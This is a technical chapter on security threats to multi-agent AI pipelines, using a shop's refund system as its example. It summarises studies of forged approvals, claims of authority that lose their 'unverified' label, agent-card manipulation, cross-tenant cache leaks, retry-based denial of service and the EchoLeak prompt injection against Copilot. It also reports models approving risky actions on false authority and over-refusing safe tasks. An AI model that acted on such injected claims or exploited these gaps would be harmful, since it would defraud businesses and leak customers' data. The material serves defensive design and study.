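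Like a signed claim record, a signed card may still be false. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people, judging only the cards' text, classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent with the claim that it "should be the top recommendation". Its publisher could have signed the card with that claim in it.

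A system that knows which agent is asking must still decide what that agent may do in the current task. The AGNTCY project, which develops identity software for agents, explains in its post *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. The request can travel up through the agents that delegated the work until it reaches a person. However, the protocol doesn't define what the person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

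An A2A request also does not name the skill that the caller wants to use. The receiving agent infers it from free text, so a policy program has no operation name to look up. AGNTCY suggests that callers declare the operation, provided that a declaration can only narrow the caller's existing permissions. Otherwise, a caller could gain a permission just by declaring it. AGNTCY's software can already enforce standing permissions, such as which tools an agent may use in general, but its design for permissions specific to a single task is unfinished.

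*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests how authority travels through several agents in a healthcare reimbursement system much like the refund pipeline. A client's request passes through a Patient Agent and a Hospital Agent to an Insurance Agent. Each agent signs the request it sends, and a separate authorisation record travels with the requests. This record includes the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the permitted action, and expires after a set time. Both the requests and the record have single-use numbers to prevent replay.

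The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, including impersonation, altered amounts and replayed requests. In the remaining case, a test of one component, Donno and colleagues added permission to approve reimbursements to what the Patient Agent passed to the Hospital Agent. The code checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but not that permissions stayed the same or shrank at each step:

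Scope<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ Scope<sub>i</sub>

In a separate experiment, the Hospital Agent itself was dishonest. The agents protected the authorisation record with a code computed from a shared secret key, so anyone who could check the record could also produce a valid new one, and the code did not identify which key holder had written it. The Hospital Agent raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code, and signed its request with its own genuine key. The altered request passed every check.

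Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature on the record through every stage, or using capabilities that an intermediary can restrict but not extend. The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time.

### Claims of authority that lose their caveats

A customer can also use a manager's authority without imitating the manager's account. Suppose the customer writes in an e-mail that a manager has already agreed to the refund. The Extractor accurately records "customer says a manager agreed", the Assessor shortens this to "manager agreed", and the Reviewer approves the claim.

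Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this "verification-status laundering" and shows that it can happen without an attacker. Hu wrote 40 requests for risky actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each came with a note claiming the action was authorised. When Hu removed the note's "unverified" marking and its attribution to another agent, the approval rate rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Some other models hardly responded to the marking, including Mistral-7B, which approved every request even when the note was marked unverified.

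Hu then passed marked notes through models doing ordinary tasks. Five summarisers stated the claim as fact in 10% to 13% of outputs, and five models that compressed notes for long-term memory did so in 36% to 90%. The results below are from a complete pipeline, with one summariser and one memory model before the reviewing model.

| Reviewing model | Approval of risky actions, marking intact | Approval of risky actions, after the pipeline | Rejection of safe actions, marking intact | Rejection of safe actions, after the pipeline |
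|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The marking made the reviewing models more cautious about all requests, including 16 harmless ones, so they were never very good at telling harmless requests from risky ones. A better summariser kept the warning in 98% of cases, yet the models still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. Telling the reviewing models to reject unverified authorisation worked for some, but others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. Most of these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may handle the warning better.

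Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, instead of leaving it in prose that the next model may rewrite. In the refund pipeline, ordinary code could look for the manager's approval in the shop's system and record the result in a field that no model can change. The Payer could read that field directly, so the check would not depend on the Reviewer's interpretation.

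### Permission checks outside the model

Many developers limit an agent by choosing which tools it can use. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that this leaves an important decision to the model. Giving an agent a refund tool establishes that it may issue refunds in general, but not that it may send a specific amount to a specific account.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them restrict which tools or actions are available, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before carrying it out. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's servers may have further controls that aren't in the public code.

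The risk depends partly on the model. In a test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic disguised unauthorised actions as necessary steps in the user's task. Cheaper models that companies might use for large volumes of requests attempted the actions 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models, one of which never attempted them. These figures count attempts in a test environment, so they measure how often a later check would have to intervene.

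The paper's solution, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if all of these conditions are true:

- The policy lists the tool.
- Restricted values, such as the receiving account, are on an approved list.
- The amount is a valid number within the limit.
- The call has a trusted single-use key where the policy requires one, which prevents repeated payments.

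ScopeGate refuses anything else, including calls that cause an error. The policy must come from people or systems that no model can influence, since an attacker could otherwise use the same injection to change both the request and the policy. In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 manipulated inputs and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told the reasons for each refusal. An early version had a bug that let through an amount whose value was "not a number", so policy code needs testing too.

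A general limit, like the £500 one in the manifest example, is too loose for the refund pipeline. The Payer should instead repeat the sales-record lookup for each payment. For order *o*, amount *a* and destination *d*, it would pay only if

0 < a ≤ paid(o) − refunded(o) and d = source(o)

where source(*o*) is the account that originally paid. This has much the same effect as the refund capability. It also makes it less profitable to impersonate a customer, because the money goes back to the real customer's account. Some honest claims would fail, for instance when the original card account has closed, and staff would have to handle those.

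### The four-agent experiment

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the review fails but a separate permission check remains, in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. They built a four-agent pipeline in LangGraph. The Supervisor is fixed code that sends a task to the Researcher, which retrieves and summarises information. The Validator approves or rejects the task, and the Executor carries out approved actions. The Validator and Executor correspond to the Reviewer and Payer.

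The actions affected a test database of headers from 1,000 e-mails from the former energy company Enron. The 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covered 13 types of action. Safin and colleagues ran each task with three random seeds (starting values for the model's random choices), which gave 180 trials per condition.

An optional authorisation layer had two parts. One was a single-use signed token that approved one task. The other was a policy check, in which code decided whether the requested action was allowed on the requested data. The Executor acted only if both accepted the request.

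The experiment included two attacks. In one, which the paper calls memory poisoning, a compromised routine that had the secret key for signing tokens replaced the Validator and forged an approval. In the other, called agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the real Validator read the Researcher's summary.

Safin and colleagues report four main rates:

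- The **unsafe action rate** is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of safe tasks that the system blocked.
- The **legitimate task completion rate** is the share of safe tasks that it completed, or one minus the false positive rate.
- The **judgment bypass rate** is N<sub>b</sub>/N<sub>a</sub>, where N<sub>a</sub> is the number of unsafe tasks under attack and N<sub>b</sub> is the number of those in which the attack skipped or displaced the Validator's genuine review. For forged approvals in documents, every unsafe task that the Validator approved counts as a bypass.

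| Attack | Authorisation layer | Unsafe action rate | False positive rate | Judgment bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | On, with a filter | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

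When the Validator was compromised, the attack bypassed the review every time. Every unsafe action ran with the authorisation layer off, and none ran with it on. Safin and colleagues also tested each part of the layer separately, using one seed. Tokens alone gave no protection, because an attacker with the key could sign a valid one. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. Tokens might still help against attackers without the key, but they did not test this.

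The routine that replaced the Validator never called a model, so the 100% bypass rate does not measure how easily a model can be fooled. The 0% unsafe action rate in the main runs is also limited evidence, because the policy copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the tasks and so was bound to be right. They repeated the test with a handwritten policy that had no access to the labels, and again no unsafe action ran. But they had written the tasks as well as the policy, and the policy matched the labels on all 60. The experiment therefore shows that the Executor enforced a correct policy whatever the Validator did. A shop's policy would probably have gaps, as the conditions in Koomullil's file-system test did.

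When documents contained forged approvals, the Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, so no unsafe action ran even without the authorisation layer. The Validator also rejected about half of the safe tasks, apparently because the forged approval made them look suspicious too. The authorisation layer can only block actions that the Validator has approved, so the lower false positive rate with the layer on (49.1% instead of 59.3%) is not evidence that it helped. The 49.1% estimate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 28.1% to 70.0%.

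The filter was an additional call to the same model, placed between the Researcher and the Validator. It removed any claim that someone had already checked or approved the task. The false positive rate fell to 7.4%, so legitimate task completion rose from 50.9% to 92.6%. However, the Validator now approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), all of which the policy check stopped. Safin and colleagues suggest that the Validator had previously rejected tasks out of general suspicion, and made a few mistakes once it had to judge the tasks themselves.

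The forged approvals were conspicuous, which probably explains why the Validator so readily treated them as suspect and why the filter worked so well. In a separate comparison, the filter distinguished all 60 attacked inputs from all 60 clean ones. A more plausible forgery could get past both the Validator and the filter. The experiment used only one model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and one pipeline design.

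### A second model as the only control

A developer might object that these safeguards are unnecessary if a good enough second model reviews the first. The best evidence for this view comes from the Agent Card study, in which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had models check cards for deception. The reviewer was a separate instance with no tools or memory, so a successful attack on it could do little by itself. The strongest reviewer, GPT-5.5, detected 97.0% of 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged only one of 60 unaltered ones. Some of these manipulations, such as exaggerated claims in ordinary marketing language, would be hard to catch with fixed rules.

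The quality of the reviewer made a large difference, though. On 260 artificial cards, detection rates across nine models ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 found 25 of the 28 that people had judged suspicious or malicious, but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards. A shop that rejected legitimate refunds at that rate would soon have to weaken or remove its reviewer.

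Better models will reduce these errors, but an attacker can try more than once. If a reviewer misses a fraction *q* of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

With q = 0.03, this probability passes 50% at the 23rd attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts. The shop could limit claims per customer, again with ordinary code.

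Adding a reviewer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first model. If two models each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But the same story can mislead both the Assessor and the Reviewer, so their mistakes are not independent. An attacker can also write text aimed at the reviewer. In the Agent Card study, the detection rate for such text in altered cards ranged from 20% to 97%, depending on the model.

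Even a perfect reader could not tell from the recommendation alone whether a manager approved the refund or what the customer originally paid. The shop could give the Reviewer access to those records, but code can compare an amount with a sales record more reliably, and persuasive text can't change the result. The Reviewer is more useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether a customer's description of the damage is plausible. If it gets one of those wrong, the Payer's check still limits the loss to the price of the order.

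## Disclosure, denial of service and repudiation in a pipeline

Even when the Payer sends the right amount, the accompanying e-mail can do harm because no stage checks what the reasons reveal.

### Another customer's data in the reasons

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a flickering lamp. The Assessor searches the company files for similar claims, finds one from May, and recommends paying because the shop "refunded Maria Lopez of 12 Mill Lane for the same fault". The Reviewer rightly approves, since the lamp does seem to be faulty. The Payer sends £40 and e-mails the customer the reasons, which disclose Maria Lopez's name, address and purchase.

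The disclosure in the lamp case happened without an attack. The Assessor had permission to read old claims, the Reviewer's task was to judge the refund, and the Payer copies whatever text it finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi model a leak of patient records as a sequence in which an attacker takes over the channel that carries prompts and then injects instructions. An analyst who looked only for such sequences would miss the lamp case, although the 1999 memo's definition of a threat includes accidents. Some disclosures do need an attacker and several steps, such as the one in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A dishonest customer could also make the disclosure in the lamp case more likely by asking how the shop had treated similar claims.

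The data leaves through flow 10, the e-mail to the customer. Encrypting that flow would protect against eavesdropping, but the wrong person would still receive Maria Lopez's address. Flow 4 is a better place to act. Ordinary code could give the Assessor only the returns policy and the claiming customer's records. If earlier claims are useful evidence, the code could supply a total, such as "14 of 200 buyers reported flickering".

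The shop could also have the Assessor pick a reason from a fixed list and have the Payer send a paragraph that staff wrote for that reason. Customers would then get less specific explanations. A filter that searches outgoing e-mails for names and addresses would keep the detail but would miss a phrase like "the dentist on Mill Lane".

### Context that the next stage doesn't need

The same problem exists inside the pipeline, where it is easy to overlook. A developer may not know in advance which details will matter, so it is convenient to give each stage the whole claim record.

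| Stage | What it needs | What it might also receive |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Item, price, date, description of the fault | Customer's name, address and account number |
| Reviewer | Recommendation and the evidence for it | Other customers' data quoted in the reasons |
| Payer | Decision, order number, amount, e-mail address | The Assessor's full reasoning |

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks of private data in systems where a coordinating agent assigns work to other agents. The leakage rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. Auditing only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

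A leak to another stage does less harm than a leak to a stranger, but every stage that holds the data can leak it further, for example into a log or to an outside provider. Giving a stage less context can also weaken its checks, and the Reviewer already receives too little to detect a false amount.

### Caches shared between tenants

Data can also leak between tenants, the separate customers of a shared service, sometimes because of an ordinary software fault. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a problem in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed active users' names, e-mail addresses and payment details. Prompt caching can also leak data between tenants, though this route is less familiar.

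A provider can store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so that the reply starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a shared design in which the software looks up stored calculations by their text, regardless of who sent it. One tenant can therefore send a guess and infer from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent the same words.

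Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. They compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results.

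Commercial providers now generally keep a separate cache for each organisation, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*. This doesn't help when an intermediary sends many customers' requests through one account. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source gateways of this kind with a test of four requests:

1. Alice sends a long new text.
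2. Bob, another customer of the gateway, sends the same text.
3. Alice sends it again.
4. Bob sends an unrelated text.

The provider reports how much of each prompt came from the cache. If the second and third requests show reuse and the others show none, Bob has read a cache entry that Alice created. All five gateways allowed this for both OpenAI and Anthropic models when customers shared an account, and none gave customers separate accounts by default. On OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, Sun and colleagues found the leak for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, which carried 33.7% of the volume. On one production route, they recovered eight consecutive pieces of a test text, a total of 16 bits of information.

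A refund customer sees only an e-mail and could hardly exploit this, but another user of the shop's gateway could. A cache match must start at the first word of the prompt, and the Assessor's standing instructions come before the claim, so an attacker would need those instructions first. A competitor with a leaked copy could confirm that somebody on the gateway uses them, then add guesses about a particular claim. The refund diagram doesn't show the cache because it belongs to the provider, so the analyst would have to add it as a data store.

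Delaying replies to cached prompts does not reliably hide that they were cached. When a cached prompt finishes early, every request waiting behind it also starts earlier, and an attacker can detect this by timing unrelated requests of their own. Sun and Xiao tested this on one server running at up to half its capacity. For texts of at least 256 tokens, a single attempt had an advantage (detection rate minus false alarm rate) of 0.98 or more. They recommend giving each group of users its own cache when the groups should not see each other's data.

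A gateway can't always get enough separate caches from the provider. Anthropic, for example, allows 100 workspaces per organisation. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gateway add an identifier derived from the customer's login to the prompt. If the identifier comes after the public part of the prompt, customers can still share the calculations for that part. The extra cost is then 1.7% to 2.5% in Sun and colleagues' model.

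Semantic caches are riskier because they store answers. As *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains, such a cache returns an old answer when a new question is similar enough to the one that produced it. If the shop used one for the Assessor, the flickering lamp might simply bring back the recommendation written for Maria Lopez. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes a rule that prevents this by allowing reuse only for the same user:

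HIT(k, u) ⟺ ∃i : u<sub>i</sub> = u ∧ sim(k, k<sub>i</sub>) ≥ τ

Here *k* is the new question in numerical form, *u* is the user, k<sub>i</sub> and u<sub>i</sub> are the corresponding values for a stored entry, and τ is the required similarity. The rule reduces reuse, which raises costs. Few customers send the same claim twice, so the refund pipeline would gain almost nothing from the cache under this rule.

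### One e-mail, 1,601 calls

The refund pipeline normally makes three model calls per claim. Suppose the shop starts accepting claims for several items, with one Assessor call and one Reviewer call for each. If a call fails or its output does not pass the format check, the code retries it up to three times. A customer then sends a PDF that lists 200 items. After one call to the Extractor, the pipeline may make this many calls:

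1 + 200 × 2 × 4 = 1,601

The 2 stands for the two stages and the 4 for the first attempt plus three retries. In general, for *n* items, *s* stages per item and *r* retries, the maximum is 1 + *n* × *s* × (1 + *r*). Without retries, the same PDF would cause 401 calls. Retries are meant for brief faults, but a customer can trigger them deliberately by describing items in a way that makes the model break the required format. Retries also multiply across layers. If the library that calls the provider also retries three times, each call can take up to 16 attempts, and the maximum rises to 6,401.

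The amount of text can grow even faster than the number of calls. If each of 200 Assessor calls receives the whole 200-item claim record, the calls receive 40,000 item descriptions in total, before any retries. Sending each call only its own item reduces the total to 200, which saves money and protects privacy.

The shop pays for all this, and honest customers have to wait. If the provider allowed the shop 100 calls a minute, this one claim could use the whole allowance for 16 minutes. A limit on e-mails per customer would not help, because the customer sent only one.

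The refund pipeline's fixed order rules out loops between stages. If the shop let the Reviewer return a recommendation to the Assessor for revision, a claim with contradictory evidence could pass between the two stages until something stopped it. Five rounds per item would raise the maximum from 1,601 calls to 8,001.

Loops also occur without an attacker. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 120 agent runs that found agents repeating the same actions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) treats loops as a separate kind of failure, in which agents keep pursuing an unresolved goal without progress. Its method uses a model to compare the goals, actions and results of successive rounds, which is useful for diagnosis afterwards, but a counter in ordinary code can stop a loop without that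 analysis.

**Limits.** The shop can set several limits, each of which covers a gap in the others:

- **Items per claim.** With at most 20 items, the maximum falls to 161 calls. Staff can handle longer claims.
- **Retries per run.** A shared allowance of 20 retries would hold the 200-item claim to 421 calls.
- **Rounds between stages.** After two or three rounds, the claim goes to a person.
- **Calls, tokens and spending per run.** Code checks the remaining budget before each call and keeps the count where no model can change it.
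- **Spending per customer per day.** Otherwise an attacker could send many claims that each stay within the limits.

A daily limit for the whole shop is a sensible last resort, but an attacker who uses it up blocks every other customer. When a run reaches a limit, the Payer should pay nothing and staff should take over the claim. If unfinished reviews counted as approvals, a customer could get a claim approved by adding items until the Reviewer reached its limit.

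An attacker can also deny service without causing any extra calls. In the experiment by Safin and colleagues, forged approvals made the Validator reject about half of the safe tasks. A customer who tried this by e-mail would mostly block their own claim, but similar text in the Assessor's long-term memory could block other people's claims.

### Who decided?

Suppose the shop has not yet added the sales-record check and pays £400 for a £40 lamp. A manager wants to know who decided this. The Payer acted on an approval, the Reviewer approved a reasonable-looking recommendation, the Assessor relied on the claim record, and the Extractor copied a figure from the PDF. Every step looks defensible given the one before it.

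Repudiation threats come from the people and companies involved rather than from the models. The customer may deny having sent that figure, an employee may deny having edited a prompt, and the provider may deny that its model wrote the recommendation. Running the claim again would not settle the dispute, because a model can give different answers to the same input and the provider may have updated it since. A second run could record £40 even if the first recorded £400.

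Researchers study a related problem called failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step responsible when a group of agents fails at a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When dataset, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sup>(i,t)</sup> be the run as it would have gone if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The error is decisive if

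Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The best automatic method for identifying agents was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying steps, with 14.2% accuracy, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Results have since improved. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs, including everything each agent received. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) first pick out the steps that seem to have contributed to the final result, so the model has less to read.

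| Study | Failed runs | Correct task answer supplied? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | In half the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete logs from three systems | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
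| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the studies used different models and logs. Still, even recent methods miss the exact step at least half the time, and long runs remain especially hard.

High scores elsewhere need some caution. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one part of this set, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these examples scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

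Some failures may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts reviewing a set of 289 logs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

The definitions also differ. By the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the £400 refund is the Extractor's error, because a correct record would have prevented it. Chen and colleagues would blame a later stage if it was supposed to catch such errors and didn't. The Reviewer is never given the receipt, so it could not have caught this one, and the fault then lies with whoever designed the review. A shop can avoid much of this argument by writing down beforehand which stage must check which fact, and giving that stage the evidence to do so.

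The refund pipeline is easier to investigate than most systems in these studies because it has four stages in a known order. An investigator can compare the receipt, the record, the recommendation and the approval in turn. If the shop used a model for this, the customer's text in the log might cause it to identify the wrong stage as the source of the fault.

### What a log must hold

Chen and colleagues also measured how incomplete logs affect their method. When they removed the agents' inputs and kept the outputs, its accuracy fell from 66% to 56% for agents and from 30% to 19% for steps. Many simple logs omit inputs, because recording a model's answer takes much less space than recording its full input. The following list for the refund pipeline builds on the fields that Chen and colleagues recorded.

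| What to record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Claim number, stage, time and attempt number | The order of events, including retries |
| Complete input, with the prompt as the model received it | Whether the Assessor read £40 or £400 |
| Complete output | What the stage wrote, since a rerun may differ |
| Model, version and settings | Whether somebody changed the model |
| Versions of prompts, company files and tool descriptions | Whether a stage followed an outdated rule |
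| Source of each important fact | Whether a manager's consent came from the shop's records or from the customer |
| Payment order and the provider's reply | What the Payer requested and what happened |
| Results of checks, and the name of any human approver | Which rule or person allowed the payment |

File versions are easy to leave out of a log. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test in which an instruction file sets the limit for the ordinary payment route at $50,000, although the current policy says $25,000. An agent that follows the file wrongly sends a $45,000 invoice by the ordinary route. Without a record of which version the agent read, an investigator who reads the corrected file would conclude that the agent had ignored it.

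The code around each stage should write the log entries, because a model's account of why it approved a refund is generated text that the customer may have influenced. Stages should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Somebody outside the team that runs the pipeline should control the log, since an employee who edited a prompt might also want to edit the log. If a provider signs its replies, the log should keep the signatures as evidence of where the text came from.

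### Full logs and private data

A log that meets these requirements contains every customer's e-mail, every receipt, and whatever company information the Assessor read, so it may well be the most revealing store in the pipeline. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with records of where training data came from. Attackers can alter these records to disguise poisoned data, and very detailed records may leak information about the infrastructure.

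The shop can reduce the conflict by splitting the log. A long-lived index holds claim numbers, times, versions, decisions and hashes of the inputs and outputs. A separate encrypted store holds the full text, which only a few investigators can access and which the shop deletes once the period for disputes has passed. Neither should contain passwords, keys or full card numbers.

After the text is gone, if a customer produces an e-mail and says it is the one they sent, the shop can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. But if nobody kept a copy, the shop cannot recover the text from the hash. Hashes can also leak short or predictable data, because anyone can hash every possible account number until one matches, so the shop should compute them with a secret key.

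Deleting names from the stored text can destroy evidence an investigation needs. In the lamp case, the log would show that the Assessor quoted "[name] of [address]" and that the Payer sent it, but nobody could tell which customer to warn. Replacing each name with a consistent code, and keeping the key in the restricted store, would let most staff follow what happened without identifying Maria Lopez.

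## Attacks that cross several stages

The Assessor, the Reviewer and the Payer had each worked as designed when the shop's e-mail disclosed Maria Lopez's address. That disclosure was accidental, but an attacker can plan such a sequence deliberately. Some security specialists therefore argue that a system can be vulnerable even if every component has passed its own STRIDE review.

### Four components that pass review

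In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), security architect Christian Schneider makes this argument with a hypothetical company assistant that reads e-mail, looks up documents and uses tools. In his example, a reviewer ticks off each of the assistant's four components. The last column below adds a question that each tick leaves unanswered.

| Component | Why the reviewer ticks it | Open question |
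|---|---|---|
| E-mail intake | Access to the mailbox needs a login, and standard controls partly check senders | Who can put text into the mailbox? |
| Document retrieval | It filters its inputs and does not directly trust what it retrieves | What will the next component do with the text? |
| Planner (the model) | Access controls protect the model and its prompt | Whose words can change the plan? |
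| Tool connectors | They allow only approved tools and check permissions | Who benefits from an approved call, and who sees the result? |

An attacker e-mails the company some instructions. The retrieval component passes them to the planner, the instructions change the planner's goal, and the approved tools collect private data and send it out. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break an access control. Schneider thinks STRIDE handles such attacks badly because text can influence a decision long after it arrives, the cause and the harm lie in different components, and each step uses a function that works as designed.

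The fault in this example lies more with the four ticks than with STRIDE. The planner got its tick because few people can log in to the model, but tampering and elevation of privilege also cover attacks by people who can influence it from outside. A reviewer who knew about prompt injection would not have ticked the planner. The healthcare study worked element by element and still listed indirect prompt injection as tampering with the model.

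A review of single elements is much worse at showing how serious the threat is. To judge that, the reviewer has to follow the arrows in both directions, as when placing trust boundaries, back to the strangers who can supply the text and forward to the points where data can leave the company. Examining interactions one pair at a time is not enough. Schneider similarly concludes that the attack looks compliant if the analyst applies STRIDE to each component, but "If you STRIDE the attack path, it doesn't." The main problem is therefore what the reviewer examines, whether or not STRIDE also needs new categories.

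### Schneider's five zones

To trace such paths, Schneider sorts a system into five zones. The trust levels below come from his slides, *Every Component Passed Review*.

| Zone | Contents | How far to trust it | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input surfaces | Prompts, e-mails, documents, tool descriptions | Not at all | Customer's e-mail and PDF |
| 2. Planning and reasoning | Interpreting goals and choosing tools | Not for instructions found in the context | The three models |
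| 3. Tool execution | Database queries, payments, running code | Only for the current task | The Payer |
| 4. Memory and state | Conversations, intermediate results, long-term memory | Uncertain | Shared state |
| 5. Inter-agent communication | Messages between agents | As far as the other agent's worst input | Hand-offs between models |

The slides also call the zones trust domains, which doesn't suit the refund pipeline. The Extractor and the Reviewer would share zone 2, although only the Reviewer can release money. The zones work better as labels for the parts of a route. Schneider's method uses them in eight steps:

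1. Assign every component to a zone, and draw the data flows and trust boundaries.
2. List the ways an attacker could get content into each zone.
3. Follow a realistic attack from each entry point. At every step, ask what could go wrong, which control would stop it, and what happens if that control fails.
4. Turn the most serious paths into attack trees.
5. Label the steps in each tree with names from a published list of threats.
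6. Choose controls, and note which of them a certification standard requires.
7. Suppose that each control fails, or that the attacker knows about it, and go through the tree again.
8. Check whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination in the last step the "lethal trifecta". The refund pipeline shows why this check should cover whole paths. The Assessor reads company files and the customer's text but has no tool for sending anything, so alone it has only two of the three properties. The Payer supplies the third by e-mailing the Assessor's reasons to the customer.

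One of Schneider's scenarios closely resembles the refund pipeline. A customer's message misleads the agent that sorts requests, a second agent passes the instructions on, and a third changes an account because the request came from another agent in the system. A supervising agent logs everything as legitimate, since every agent followed the protocol. To detect the attack, the company would have to compare the whole sequence with what the customer asked for. Schneider would also stop the agent that reads customers' messages from instructing the one that changes accounts. His evidence that ordinary reviews miss such paths is his consulting experience, and he sells assessments that use this method.

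### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs built it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

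In EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail. The attack took effect when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that e-mail along with internal material. The following table draws on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), an account from the team that discovered the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study. Both use other classifications, so the STRIDE categories are one interpretation of the attack.

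| Boundary crossing | What happens | Safeguard that failed | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside e-mail to model | The sender's instructions enter the model's context | A classifier for injected prompts | Tampering |
| Model to internal data | The model selects sensitive data on the sender's behalf | None | Elevation of privilege |
| Model to employee's screen | The answer contains an image address with the data inside it, and does not mention the e-mail | A filter for outside links, and Copilot's references to its sources | Tampering, repudiation |
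| Browser to a Microsoft Teams service | The browser requests the image automatically | A list of domains the browser may contact | Elevation of privilege |
| Teams service to attacker's server | The request delivers the data | None | Information disclosure |

A review that checks each flow separately could miss this attack at the third crossing. The employee is allowed to see the data, so an analyst who checks that flow for information disclosure finds nothing. The disclosure happens two crossings later, when the browser and the Teams service act on the model's output.

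Ravia regards the second crossing as the core of the attack and compares it to a program with few privileges using a more powerful one to reach protected resources, which is the confused deputy problem again. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, because the browser trusted its address and the service would fetch other addresses on request.

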